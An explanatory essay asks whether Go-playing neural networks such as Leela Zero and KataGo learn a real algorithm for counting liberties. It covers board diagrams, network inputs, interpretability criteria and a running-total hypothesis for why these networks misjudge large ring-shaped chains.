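# Do trained Go networks learn an algorithm for counting liberties, and how can one test it?

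## What are liberties, and what does a Go network know about them?

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones do not move, but players can capture enemy stones, which removes them from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successors are stronger, and open-source programs of the same kind, such as Leela Zero and KataGo, run on an ordinary PC with a good graphics card.

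All of these programs rely on neural networks that take in a position and evaluate it. The evaluations are usually good, including about which stones will live or die, but they can be badly wrong about some large chains of stones, especially chains that form a ring. One explanation is that the networks have learned a way of counting that works on ordinary shapes but fails on rings. To assess that explanation, we need to know what there is to count and how much of the count each program gives its network as input.

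### Chains, liberties and races

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a chain. Diagonal contact does not join them. The empty points directly next to a chain are its liberties. They belong to the whole chain, so a stone with no empty point beside it stays on the board as long as its chain has a liberty somewhere, even on the far side of the board. A chain with one liberty left is in atari. If the opponent plays on that liberty, the whole chain is removed from the board.

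A group with two real eyes can never be captured. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. An opponent's stone inside a one-point eye has no liberty of its own, so the move works only if it takes the group's last liberty. A second eye prevents this, because the group still has a liberty there.

Exact counts matter most when two groups have surrounded each other and neither has two eyes. Each side then fills the other's liberties, and the group that runs out first dies. Here is a small race on the bottom edge of the board, with X for Black, O for White and dots for empty points:

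```
4   O O O X X X
3   O . O X X X
2   O X X O . X
1   O . X O . X
    A B C D E F
```

Suppose White's stones on the left and Black's on the right connect to groups that already have two eyes. Black's chain of three stones (B2, C2, C1) is fighting White's chain of two (D2, D1). White's chain has two liberties, the empty points E2 and E1, and Black's chain also has two, B3 and B1. The stone at C1 is on the edge of the board, which adds no liberties. B1 is next to two black stones, B2 and C1, but counts only once because a single white stone fills it. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which describes a network with liberty counts among its inputs, illustrates the same two rules.

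Each chain has two liberties, so whoever moves first wins. If White starts at B1, Black's chain is in atari. Black fills E1 and puts White in atari too, but White plays B3 and captures three stones. Now suppose Black counts the liberties of each stone separately and adds them up. B2 has two, C2 has none and C1 has one, which makes three, because B1 is counted twice. Black then believes he is a move ahead and can safely play elsewhere on the board. When he does, White plays B1 and the chain dies.

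Real races are often more complicated than this one. The opponent may need to play preparatory moves before safely filling some liberties, so the number of moves needed for a capture can differ from the number of liberties.

### From a position to a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the design of AlphaGo Zero, which Leela Zero and KataGo both build on. AlphaGo Zero's network takes as input a stack of 19 by 19 grids of zeros and ones, known as planes. One plane might hold a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and a 0 everywhere else.

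The basic operation is a 3 by 3 convolution. For every point on the board, it computes a new number from the 3 by 3 square around that point in all the grids of the stack, using the same weights at every point. Each layer of AlphaGo Zero has 256 sets of these weights, called filters, so it produces 256 new grids, or channels. After each convolution, the network rescales the numbers and usually sets the negative ones to zero.

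A residual block applies two convolutions to its input and adds the result to the input instead of replacing it. If *x* is the stack of channels that enters the block and *F*(*x*) is the result of the two convolutions, the block outputs max(0, *x* + *F*(*x*)). Information can therefore persist in a channel while later blocks adjust it. One convolution carries information one point in any direction and one block carries it two, so information from one end of a long chain reaches the other only after many layers. The AlphaGo Zero networks had 39 or 79 convolutional layers.

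The network ends in two short branches. The policy branch outputs 362 numbers, which become probabilities for the 361 points of the board and for passing. The value branch outputs one number between −1 and 1, estimating the game's outcome for the player to move.

KataGo differs in that two or three of its blocks include global pooling, a step that takes the mean and maximum of a channel over the entire board and feeds them back to every point (Wu 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). This carries some information across the board in a single step. But a board-wide mean combines all the chains, so pooling alone does not give the liberties of any one chain.

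A program of this family does not simply play the move with the highest policy probability. It first runs a tree search through possible continuations. At each position *s* in the tree, AlphaGo Zero's search follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *P* is the policy's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, *Q* is the average of the value outputs from positions reached after it, and *c*<sub>puct</sub> is a constant that sets how much the search explores. At first, the policy determines which moves the search tries. As the tries add up, the second term shrinks and the average value determines the choice instead. When the search reaches a position that is new to the tree, it runs the network on that position once, stores the policy output there, and adds the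 value output to the averages for the moves that led there. When the search ends, a program playing a serious game plays the move it has tried most often. The number of positions examined before a move is called visits. In AlphaGo Zero's training games, each search ran 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds.

The search adds a lot of strength. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's network without search, playing its most probable move, at 3,055 Elo points, and the full program with five seconds per move at 5,185. On that scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins three games in four.

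Search also complicates any test of counting, because the code that runs it applies the rules of Go exactly. When a continuation fills a chain's last liberty, the code removes the chain, and the network next receives a board without those stones. A program can therefore find a capture even if its network misjudges the chain in atari, provided the search explores that line. Good play at many visits is thus weak evidence about what the network computes, and the policy and value outputs without search are better evidence.

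### What the training rewards

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. Each position from those games supplies two targets: *π*, the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and *z*, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

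The first term penalises a value output *v* that is far from the game's result, the second penalises a policy output *p* that is far from the search's move probabilities, and the third penalises large weights.

Leela Zero, which its developers describe as a fairly faithful reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, has no liberty counts in its training data. For each position, the data contains sixteen grids of stones, a digit for the side to move, 362 search probabilities and the outcome. If such a network learns to count liberties, it does so because counting helps to predict moves and winners. An error on a shape that hardly ever arises in self-play adds almost nothing to the training loss.

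For KataGo, Wu added training targets for the opponent's next move, the final score, and which player owns each point of the board when the game ends. He argued that a single win or loss doesn't identify which region the network misjudged, whereas the ownership target puts the error where the mistake was. If the network wrongly marks a chain as living, for example, the error appears at the chain's own points. This is much closer to feedback on a liberty count than anything in Leela Zero's training, though it still concerns the fate of the stones rather than how many liberties they have.

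### What each program starts from

The four programs differ most in their inputs.

| Program | Input planes | Liberties in the input | Ladders in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | 48 | 1 to 7 exactly, then "8 or more" | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | 17 | None | None |
| Leela Zero | 18 | None | None |
| KataGo (2019 paper) | 18 | 1, 2 or 3, with no mark above that | Yes |

A ladder is a chase in which one side gives atari move after move, often across the whole board, until the fleeing stones run out of room.

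The original AlphaGo had the most help. Its input planes, listed in Silver (2016), included eight for the number of liberties of each stone's chain, eight for the liberties that would result from playing at each point, sixteen for how many stones a move would capture or expose to capture, and two for ladders. Its policy network also trained on 29.4 million positions from human games before training on self-play.

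One comparison in that work nearly isolates the effect of the liberty planes. The researchers trained versions of the policy network on the first 12 and the first 20 planes, and judging by the order of the feature list, the eight extra planes are the liberty planes. The network picked the human expert's move in 54.7 per cent of test positions with or without them. Against the full 48-plane network, with neither side searching, it won 30 per cent of games without them and 38 per cent with them. The 12-plane network may have already worked out most of what it needed from the stones, or an exact count may seldom decide a move but decide the game when it does. Averages over whole games can't show which explanation is right.

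AlphaGo Zero dropped all of these handcrafted features. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) stressed that it takes only the black and white stones as input. Eight planes give the current player's stones at the latest eight time steps, eight give the opponent's, and one gives the colour to move. Even without liberty planes, it beat AlphaGo Master, which had the same architecture but kept the handcrafted features, by 89 games to 11. Master had also started from human games, so the match does not isolate the effect of the features. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

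Leela Zero keeps AlphaGo Zero's sixteen stone planes but encodes the colour to move in two planes, one filled with 1s when Black is to move and the other when White is. This helps the network detect the edge of the board. A convolution at the edge reaches past it, and the network fills the missing points with zeros. Empty points are also zeros in the stone planes, so a plane filled with 1s distinguishes a liberty from a point off the board. AlphaGo Zero's single colour plane was all 1s for Black and all 0s for White, which made the edge easier to detect when Black was to move, according to Leela Zero's documentation. With two planes, one is always filled with 1s. The network has to work out everything else about liberties from the stones, including which stones form a chain, which empty points touch it, and which of those points have already been counted.

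KataGo's inputs lie in between. In Wu's 2019 paper, three planes mark stones with one, two and three liberties, so a chain with four liberties looks the same on them as a chain with fourteen. Three more planes mark stones that a ladder would capture, now or one or two turns ago, and another marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. Two planes mark areas that are provably safe whatever the opponent does. When Wu removed the game-specific inputs together with two small adjustments to how the program passes, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. He gave no separate figure for the liberty planes. Later KataGo networks may have different inputs.

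Whether the network learns to count liberties is therefore a different question for each program. Leela Zero's network has to compute any liberty count itself, even whether a chain is in atari. The original AlphaGo received exact counts up to seven as input, which leaves little to discover beyond whether it used them. With KataGo, a researcher who finds "this chain has one liberty" in the early layers may have found only a copy of the input. It is still unclear whether KataGo can tell four liberties from ten, and whether it makes proper use of the small counts it receives. Ordinary code computes those small counts correctly for chains of every shape, so if KataGo misjudges a ring-shaped chain with two liberties left, the correct number was in its input.

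## What would count as an algorithm for counting liberties?

The textbook way to count a chain's liberties is called flood fill. It keeps a list of stones to visit and a set of empty points. The list starts with any one stone of the chain.

1. Take a stone off the list.
2. Add every empty point next to that stone to the set. A set holds each member only once, so adding a point again changes nothing.
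3. Put every neighbouring stone of the same colour on the list, unless it was on the list before.
4. If the list still has stones on it, go back to step 1. If not, return the size of the set.

The race on the bottom edge in the previous section included a black chain of three stones at B2, C2 and C1. Starting from B2, flood fill runs like this:

| Stone visited | Empty points next to it | Set so far | Still on the list |
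|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | B3, B1 | B3, B1 | C2 |
| C2 | none | B3, B1 | C1 |
| C1 | B1 | B3, B1 | none |

The answer is 2. If *C* is the chain and *E*(*s*) is the set of empty points next to stone *s*, flood fill computes the size of a union, while the player who miscounted that race computed a sum:

$$\Big|\bigcup_{s\in C}E(s)\Big| \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \sum_{s\in C}|E(s)|$$

The condition in step 3 matters most when a chain contains a ring. If the procedure only avoided stepping back to the previous stone, which is enough on a chain without loops, it would circle the ring forever. It therefore has to record every stone it has visited.

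The number of stones in a chain does not determine how many liberties it has. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) illustrates the rules with a position in which one chain of four stones has three liberties, another chain of four has five, and a single stone has four.

A network could count liberties without following these steps one by one. *Mathematical Informatics* (Seiller, 2026) makes a similar point about Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. One version takes remainders, and a more detailed version finds them by repeated subtraction. Any program that follows the detailed version also implements the general one, but a program that finds remainders another way implements only the general one. Flood fill also has a general version, which combines the empty neighbours of all the chain's stones without repeats. A network that processes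 all the stones at once could implement that version.

### Four hypotheses

A network that judges most chains correctly might be computing the exact count. If so, it would do as well on a ring of thirty stones as on a branching chain of thirty, even if training had included neither. Its activations would contain the number of liberties and some equivalent of the set that prevents a point from being counted twice. Its mistakes would not depend on whether a chain closes into a ring. It might still fail on chains too long for information to cross in the available layers, but then it would have trouble with long lines as well as long rings.

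A network might instead learn an approximate algorithm, a single procedure that is right on a definable class of chains and wrong in a predictable way on others. David Wu, KataGo's creator, has proposed one, described in the next section, in which neighbouring stones pass running totals to each other. A network using it would count liberties correctly on unfamiliar branching chains, and its internal variables would be partial totals. On rings, these totals would be too high because they would include the same liberties repeatedly, and opening the ring should remove the error.

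The network might instead use many separate heuristics, with no single procedure behind them. One might recognise a corner stone with both neighbours occupied, and another a long wall with open points along one side. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues similarly ask whether chess networks learn algorithms such as look-ahead or rely on collections of simple heuristics. A Go network that relied on heuristics would handle new arrangements of familiar shapes but miscount rare shapes of every sort, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Training it on one rare shape would do little to improve its counts on the others. A researcher looking inside would find many local detectors that affect the output directly, and no shared total.

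The last hypothesis is that the network tracks another quantity that usually agrees with the liberty count. An internal variable would then fit that quantity better than it fits the liberty count. The network would generalise well wherever the two agree, but where they differ it would appear to miscount liberties even if it tracked the other quantity accurately.

### Fighting liberties

Wu makes the case for another quantity from his own experience as an expert player. He thinks a network almost certainly pays most attention to fighting liberties, the number of moves an opponent would really need to capture a group. His example is a group with two literal liberties that takes three moves to capture. One liberty is an eye, and at the other the opponent would put their own stones in atari unless they connected them first. Here is a position of that kind in the corner of the board, where the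 white stones around the outside are safe:

```
3   O O O O O O
2   X X X X O O
1   . X . O . O
    A B C D E F
```

Black's five stones have two liberties, A1 and C1. A1 is an eye, so White can play there only as the last move. If White plays C1 first, that stone and the one at D1 share a single liberty, E1, and Black captures both by playing there. White therefore has to play E1, then C1, then A1. Flood fill returns 2 for this chain, but a player racing to capture it has to count three moves.

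The number also varies with the objective. Wu points out that a group might have four fighting liberties against one enemy group and six against another, because two of the liberties or preparatory moves help in only one of the fights. Ko, in which the players could capture a single stone back and forth forever, further complicates the count. Bläser and Czerner explain that Japanese rules prevent this repetition by making a player move elsewhere before recapturing, while Chinese rules forbid any earlier position from recurring. When a capture depends on a ko, the number of moves it takes varies with who wins the ko, so no single whole number describes the group.

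Wu bases this argument on what good play requires, not on measurements of any network's activations. It fits the training, which rewards a network for predicting moves and winners, never for literal counts. But I don't think fighting liberties alone can explain the failures on rings. A ring with two liberties that the opponent can simply fill also has two fighting liberties, so a network that tracked these accurately would detect the danger. To explain the failures, the network's method of computing fighting liberties would also have to fail on rings.

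Wu, too, has suggested that networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that work almost all the time, rather than a general and correct algorithm. He took it as a sign of this that Leela Zero sometimes failed to detect that a large group was in atari. In his account, the cases where the heuristics fail are so numerous, and some of them so rare, that training never forces the network to get them all right. He added that the lack of a general algorithm is less surprising if the quantity worth counting is as loosely defined as fighting liberties.

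Wu's suggestion that the network relies on a pile of heuristics fits a little awkwardly with his proposal about running totals, which is a single procedure. On both views the network lacks an exact count, and it could well combine the two, with running totals along the chain and special rules for eyes and preparatory moves. But the views imply different errors. If running totals cause the errors, the network should handle a large branching chain correctly, however odd its shape, as long as the chain doesn't form a ring. If the network relies on heuristics, it should also fail on some large branching chains. Wu may have been explaining different mistakes, since he inferred the heuristics from Leela Zero's mistakes about large groups and the running totals from failures on rings.

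### Three criteria

Correct answers do not show which of these a network is doing. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes this point about human thought: behaviour that fits a symbolic procedure can come from a mechanism that approximates the procedure extremely well without reproducing it. A reasonable standard is that a network has an algorithm for counting liberties if it meets three criteria:

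- It uses one procedure for chains of all sizes and shapes, anywhere on the board.
- Researchers can identify the procedure's intermediate quantities inside the network.
- When researchers change those quantities, the network's outputs change accordingly.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero reads ladders, starts from an expectation much like the first criterion: the network should have the concept of a group's liberties regardless of the group's location, size and shape. Location is the easy part. A convolution uses the same weights at every point, so moving a chain a few points across the middle of the board should change little. Size and shape are a harder test. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a general form for such tests:

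$$\hat p(x)\approx \hat p(\pi(x))$$

Here *x* is a situation, *p̂* is the system's estimate of the property, and *π* is a change that should not affect that property. For liberties, *π* could bend a chain into a new shape, with enemy stones placed so that it still has two liberties. An approximate algorithm will fail this test when *π* closes the chain into a ring. It can still meet the criterion if the network applies the same procedure to the ring and the wrong total comes from that procedure.

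The intermediate quantities may not be ones a programmer would choose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a third. The network used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A quantity can also be spread across several channels. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural intermediate steps are to decide whether each pair matches. Researchers could not find those steps in any sets of individual neurons, but found them after rotating the coordinates of a layer's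 activations.

The translation from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables needs a limit on its complexity. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues which shows that, under mild assumptions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. A liberty count that appears only under a very complicated translation is therefore weak evidence that the network counts liberties.

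The third criterion has an exact form in the same work. Let *L* be the network and *H* the proposed procedure. Let *i* be a change to the network's activations, *ω*(*i*) the matching change to the procedure's variables, and *τ* the translation from activations to variables. The network implements the procedure if, for every change in an agreed set,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

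If a network implements a counting procedure, changing the network and then running it should give the same result, once translated into the procedure's terms, as making the matching change in the procedure and running that. Suppose a chain has five liberties and a researcher overwrites the network's internal count with 1. If the network uses the count, its policy output should shift towards moves that save or capture the chain, even though the board hasn't changed.

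Geiger and colleagues also hold that an internal state represents something only if the state can be wrong about it. If a ring is in atari, but the internal count is 6 and the network plays as though the ring had six liberties, then the network has a mistaken count. By contrast, a network that tracks fighting liberties could meet versions of all three criteria and have an algorithm for something other than liberties.

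### Is every network just a large table?

One might object that none of this marks a real difference, because any finite network is equivalent to a large table of cases. Each point of the board is black, white or empty, so there are at most 3<sup>361</sup> arrangements of stones, or about 10<sup>172</sup>, and one could in principle list what the network computes for each. Freeborn discusses a related worry that a network that sets negative numbers to zero between its layers can look like mere curve fitting, because the function it computes is made of finitely many linear pieces.

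But flood fill on a 19 by 19 board also amounts to a finite table, and it is still an algorithm because four short steps replace the whole table. Seiller similarly argues that listing a network's matrices doesn't give an algorithm, because an algorithm should be a much shorter description than the program that implements it. He shows that almost no very large programs have such a description. Trained networks are not random programs, so they may still have one, but researchers have to find it and can't assume it exists. For Leela Zero, whose largest network has 47 million parameters, the description would only have to cover the part that deals with liberties.

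A network of that size cannot store a list of 10<sup>172</sup> boards. It could easily store a table of local patterns, since a 3 by 3 square away from the edge has only 3<sup>9</sup>, or 19,683, possible arrangements. The collection of heuristics is therefore the more plausible kind of table.

Experiments can help distinguish a network that has memorised a table from one that has learned a rule. Freeborn trained a small network on addition modulo 113, using 60 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It soon got nearly all of these pairs right but did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect. Memorising the training pairs would not have produced those answers, so a finite network can do more than memorise.

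Compression can also be measured on mistakes. Freeborn uses a standard formula for the total length of a description,

$$L(D,H) = L(H) + L(D\mid H)$$

where *H* is a hypothesis, *D* is the data, and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. Here the data would be the network's own judgements, including the wrong ones. Imagine that a network judges whether each of 10,000 chains is in atari and gets 400 wrong. If the hypothesis is that it computes exact counts, the 400 errors are exceptions, and listing them one by one takes about 13 bits each, or more than 5,000 bits. Now suppose 390 of the errors are rings in atari that the network treats as safe, and that it makes this mistake on nearly every such ring. A procedure that overcounts on rings accounts for almost the whole list at the cost of one extra clause. If the 400 errors have nothing in common, no clause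 will shorten the list much, and the collection of heuristics becomes more plausible.

It is easy to write a clause that fits 400 mistakes after seeing them, so the fit is weak evidence that the network uses the approximate algorithm. The evidence is stronger if the algorithm correctly predicts, before the network is tested on new chains, which ones it will miscount and whether it will count too many or too few liberties.

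## How could a convolutional network count liberties, and where would it fail?

A 3 by 3 convolution can easily count the liberties of a single stone, because it reads all four points next to the stone. Chains are harder, because they may stretch across the board. Wu hypothesizes that the network carries a running total of liberties from stone to stone.

### Running totals along a chain

Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, in which each point passes information only to its neighbours at each layer. He suggests that training leads the network to use a few channels for liberty totals, with separate totals for different directions. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own, to the north, and receives a total of 3 from the east. It then passes 4 to the west. If it receives 1 from the west, it passes 2 to the east. Enemy stones pass nothing on. The estimate for the whole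 chain is the sum of the two incoming totals and the stone's own liberty, 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

For a row of stones numbered from west to east, let *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> be the number of liberties next to stone *i*. The eastbound message *e* and the westbound message *w* follow the same rule:

$$e_i^{(t)} = e_{i-1}^{(t-1)} + \ell_i \qquad\qquad w_i^{(t)} = w_{i+1}^{(t-1)} + \ell_i$$

Each message is the message received in the previous round plus the stone's own liberties. Both start at *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>, and nothing arrives from beyond the ends of the row. After *t* rounds, the total at stone *i* is

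$$T_i^{(t)} = e_i^{(t)} + w_i^{(t)} - \ell_i$$

where the subtraction is needed because both messages include the stone's own liberties.

One convolution can perform one round. It takes the neighbour's message, adds *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>, and subtracts a very large number at any point without a black stone. The network then sets negative numbers to zero, so messages stop at the end of the chain. Where a chain branches, the message sent in each direction includes the sum of the messages arriving from the other three.

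If a chain has no loops, only one path connects any two of its stones, so each stone's liberty count reaches every other stone exactly once. The totals stop changing when the messages from the furthest stones have arrived.

### Sixteen stones in a ring

Here Black has a ring of sixteen stones near the corner, and the white stones around the outside are safe:

```
7   O O O O O O O
6   O X X X X X O
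5   O X O O O X O
4   O X . O . X O
3   O X O O O X O
2   O X X X X X O
1   O O O . O O O
    A B C D E F G
```

The ring has three liberties, C4, E4 and D1, and each touches one black stone. The seven white stones inside have two, C4 and E4. If Black moves first, he can capture those seven stones. If White moves first, at D1, both sides have only C4 and E4 left. Whichever side then fills one of them loses its stones, so neither can attack safely and both groups stay on the board.

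Now apply the update rule. On a ring, the eastbound message never reaches an end, and after sixteen rounds it is back where it started and adds the same liberties again. After 40 rounds, the total at each stone includes the 40 stones on either side of it and the stone itself, which makes 81 places on a ring of 16. Eighty of these are five complete trips round the ring. The one left over is the stone directly opposite. With *L* = 3 liberties in all,

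$$T_i^{(40)} = \sum_{k=-40}^{40}\ell_{i+k} = 5L + \ell_{i+8}$$

The stones opposite B4, F4 and D2 therefore have a total of 16, and the other thirteen have 15.

To cut the ring, replace the black stone at B6 with a white one. That stone touched no liberties, so Black still has three. The white stones inside are still surrounded, because B6 touches C5 only diagonally. Black's chain is now a line of fifteen stones, and its totals settle at the right answer:

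| Rounds | Totals on the closed ring | Totals after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 or 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 8 | 3 or 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 16 | 6 or 7 | 3 |
| 24 | 9 or 10 | 3 |
| 40 | 15 or 16 | 3 |

If the network stopped after seven or eight rounds, it would be nearly right about the ring. But it would miss liberties more than eight stones away on a long chain, and no single number of rounds works for every ring and every line.

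The error should also depend on size, with smaller rings looking safer than larger ones that have the same number of liberties. After 40 rounds, a 40-stone ring with three liberties has totals of only 6 or 7, because each message has gone round just once. A 16-stone ring in atari, with only one liberty, would have a total of 5 or 6.

Wu gave an earlier version of the hypothesis in December 2022, in a forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*. In that version, the network counts eyes or liberties along the group in every direction until it reaches the ends, but on a ring it never reaches an end. A group needs only two eyes to be safe, so if the network counts a single eye twice, it will evaluate the group as permanently alive, no matter how many moves the opponent plays around the outside.

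### Small rings, and how sure Wu is

Wu doesn't expect small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, to cause trouble. A few layers are enough to cover the whole shape, the shape is extremely common in the training games, and the network has to recognise it to tell whether a group has two eyes.

The rule needs this exception even for four stones in a square, which already form a ring. On an open board they have eight liberties, two for each stone, but after 40 rounds the rule gives a total of 162. Because such squares are so common, a network applying the unmodified rule would often misjudge ordinary chains. If Wu is right, the network must combine running totals with some local treatment of small loops. He doesn't say how large a ring has to be before that treatment fails. Two convolutions cover a 5 by 5 square, so a trained network may well handle the sixteen-stone ring correctly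 and fail only on larger ones.

Wu wrote that he was more than 70 per cent confident that this is qualitatively what happens and that, even if the details are wrong, the failures come mainly from how convolutional networks work, combined with a shortage of data. That figure applies to this general claim, not to the specific update rule. He estimated that large rings whose stones are not already safe occur naturally in less than 0.1 per cent of games. Avoiding the error would take a more complex procedure that uses more of the network's capacity, and so few games would do little to train the network to use one.

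His main evidence is that KataGo's misjudgements often disappear when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. The rule predicts this, but a network that had never learned to judge rings would behave the same way. In KataGo, the running total would also have to override the input planes, which already give the correct count of three for the ring in the diagram. The hypothesis applies more directly to Leela Zero, whose input has no liberty counts.

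The failure may not depend on convolutions either. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program that uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network and loses to the same ring attack.

### Bends and gaps

Even without a ring, adding up each stone's liberties can give the wrong answer, as it did in the race on the bottom edge. The same happens with three stones in an L shape on an open board:

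```
.  .  .  .
.  X  .  .
.  X  X  .
.  .  .  .
```

The L-shaped chain of three stones has seven liberties. The upper stone touches three empty points, the corner stone two and the right-hand stone three. Adding these gives eight, because the point in the crook of the L is counted twice. For three stones in a straight line, the sum is also eight, which is the correct number of liberties.

A network could fix this error locally. The three stones and the shared liberty fit in a 2 by 2 square, so a convolution can detect the pattern and subtract one at the corner stone. The correction is harder when the two stones that share a liberty connect only through a distant part of the chain. For example, two parallel arms of a chain may have a row of empty points between them that each touch both arms. The local pattern doesn't show whether the arms belong to one chain or two, and the sum is wrong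 only if they belong to one.

On chains without loops, the rule is therefore right only if no liberty touches more than one stone in the chain, or if the network corrects for every liberty that does. These errors are limited because a liberty can touch at most four stones, so the sum includes it at most four times, whereas on a ring the total keeps growing with every round.

This distinction matters for rings that are almost closed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to beat KataGo by capturing ring-shaped groups. They found that KataGo could also misjudge a ring with one stone missing, and suggested that the network probably still treats it as a ring. A network following the literal rule should not do this. If the gap is an empty point that touches both ends of the chain, the rule counts that point twice, so the total is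 only one too high. A larger error would require messages to cross the gap. Learning to pass them across would make some sense, because stones that the opponent can't separate live or die together even before they touch. But the network's totals would then be for groups defined more loosely than in the rules of Go.

### Chains that are too long

Running totals also need enough layers. The longest path to consider is a chain that snakes over the board, filling every other row:

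```
X X X X X X X
X . . . . . .
X X X X X X X
. . . . . . X
X X X X X X X
```

On a full board, this chain has ten rows of nineteen stones and nine connecting stones, 199 in all, so its ends are 198 steps apart. Leela Zero's largest network has roughly 80 convolutions, so a message that moves one stone per convolution would cover less than half that distance. Even the middle stone, 99 steps from each end, would receive totals from only 160 of the other 198 stones.

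Shared liberties can also badly distort a sum. The snake has 162 liberties, but nearly all lie between two of its rows and touch both, so adding up stone by stone gives 333. Correcting at the bends reduces this only to 315.

No real game contains such a chain. The limit also applies only to information that passes from stone to stone along the chain. A network could instead send information straight across the gaps between rows, where the board is only 18 steps across, but it would then need another way to work out which stones belong to the chain.

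Wu saw the effects of limited depth in experiments from 2017 and 2018, which he published under the name lightvector. When the opponent destroyed one of a group's eyes, one of his networks could suggest the move that saved the group by making a second eye nearby, but not when the lost eye was too far along the chain. He added a step called chain pooling, which takes the maximum of a channel over all the stones of a chain and gives the result to each stone. With this step, the network found the move at any distance, as long as the stones were solidly connected. It also did better in large capturing races.

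But chain pooling barely affected playing strength. The first version with it won 292 of 600 games against the network without it, and predicted human moves slightly worse. Wu suggested that these positions might be too rare to matter, or that chain pooling interfered with the rest of the network. He had more hope for dilated convolutions, which take input from nine points spaced two or three apart instead of a solid 3 by 3 square. These helped on the same kinds of positions, including a race in which a five-block network had failed to respond when the opponent filled a distant liberty, but they didn't noticeably improve move prediction either.

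A related experiment suggests that networks can use nearly all of their depth when trained directly on a task that requires it. Wu trained networks only to identify stones caught in ladders. Three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders about ten spaces long, which is close to the limit of the convolutions' reach. Near that limit, the networks became less certain, giving a working ladder a probability of perhaps 70 per cent instead of more than 95. If a network trained on moves and winners behaves similarly, its liberty counts may become unreliable some way before the theoretical limit.

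### Schemes that cannot double count

Wu notes that messages could circulate safely if they carried information about where each liberty came from. For detecting atari, two numbers are enough.

Number the points of the board from 1 to 361, starting at A1 and going along each row. Each stone starts with the highest and lowest numbers among the liberties next to it. In each round, it replaces its highest number with the maximum of its own and its neighbours' in the chain:

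$$h_i^{(t)} = \max\!\Big(h_i^{(t-1)},\; \max_{j\sim i} h_j^{(t-1)}\Big)$$

Here *j* ~ *i* means that stones *j* and *i* are neighbours. The lowest number follows the same rule, with a minimum instead of a maximum. A stone without liberties starts with 0 as its highest number and 362 as its lowest, so it doesn't affect the result.

In the sixteen-stone ring, D1 is point 4, C4 is point 60 and E4 is point 62. After at most eight rounds, every stone has a highest number of 62 and a lowest number of 4. Further rounds change nothing, because the maximum of 62 and 62 is still 62. The two numbers differ, so the chain has at least two liberties. If White plays D1 and Black blunders by playing C4, only E4 remains. Both numbers then become 62, so the ring is in atari. A liberty at a bend can touch two stones, but it has the same number at both, so it is not mistaken for two liberties.

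This scheme needs three things from the network:

- It has to know where each point is on the board. A convolution uses the same weights everywhere, so this information has to come from the edges, and it may take up to 18 layers to reach the far side.
- It has to keep the numbers distinct through dozens of layers, since confusing 60 with 62 would produce a false atari. Using separate row and column numbers would mean distinguishing 19 values instead of 361.
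- It needs more layers per step. A network can build a maximum from max(*a*, *b*) = *b* + max(0, *a* − *b*), but comparing a stone with four neighbours in pairs takes three such operations in a row. Eighty convolutions would then carry the numbers about 26 steps, even without the layers spent on finding positions.

Exact counts above one take more computation. To recognise exactly two liberties, the network must also keep the second-highest number for each stone and discard duplicates whenever it combines two stones' numbers. Each further liberty adds another number and more comparisons. At the extreme, the network could use one channel per board point to mark whether that point is one of the chain's liberties. That would take 361 channels, but the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues examined has 256 in each layer.

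The network could count exactly with less computation by cutting the ring itself. It could use the same maximum rule to find the black stone with the highest number, then block messages between that stone and one of its neighbours. This would turn the ring into a line of sixteen stones, on which running totals work. At three convolutions per comparison round, finding the stone takes 24 convolutions, and the count takes another 15. Working out positions adds 18, for a total of 57, which is within Leela Zero's depth. Chains with several loops would need a more elaborate version. So for rings of moderate size, the difficulty is probably more that training seldom rewards a correct method than that the network can't represent one.

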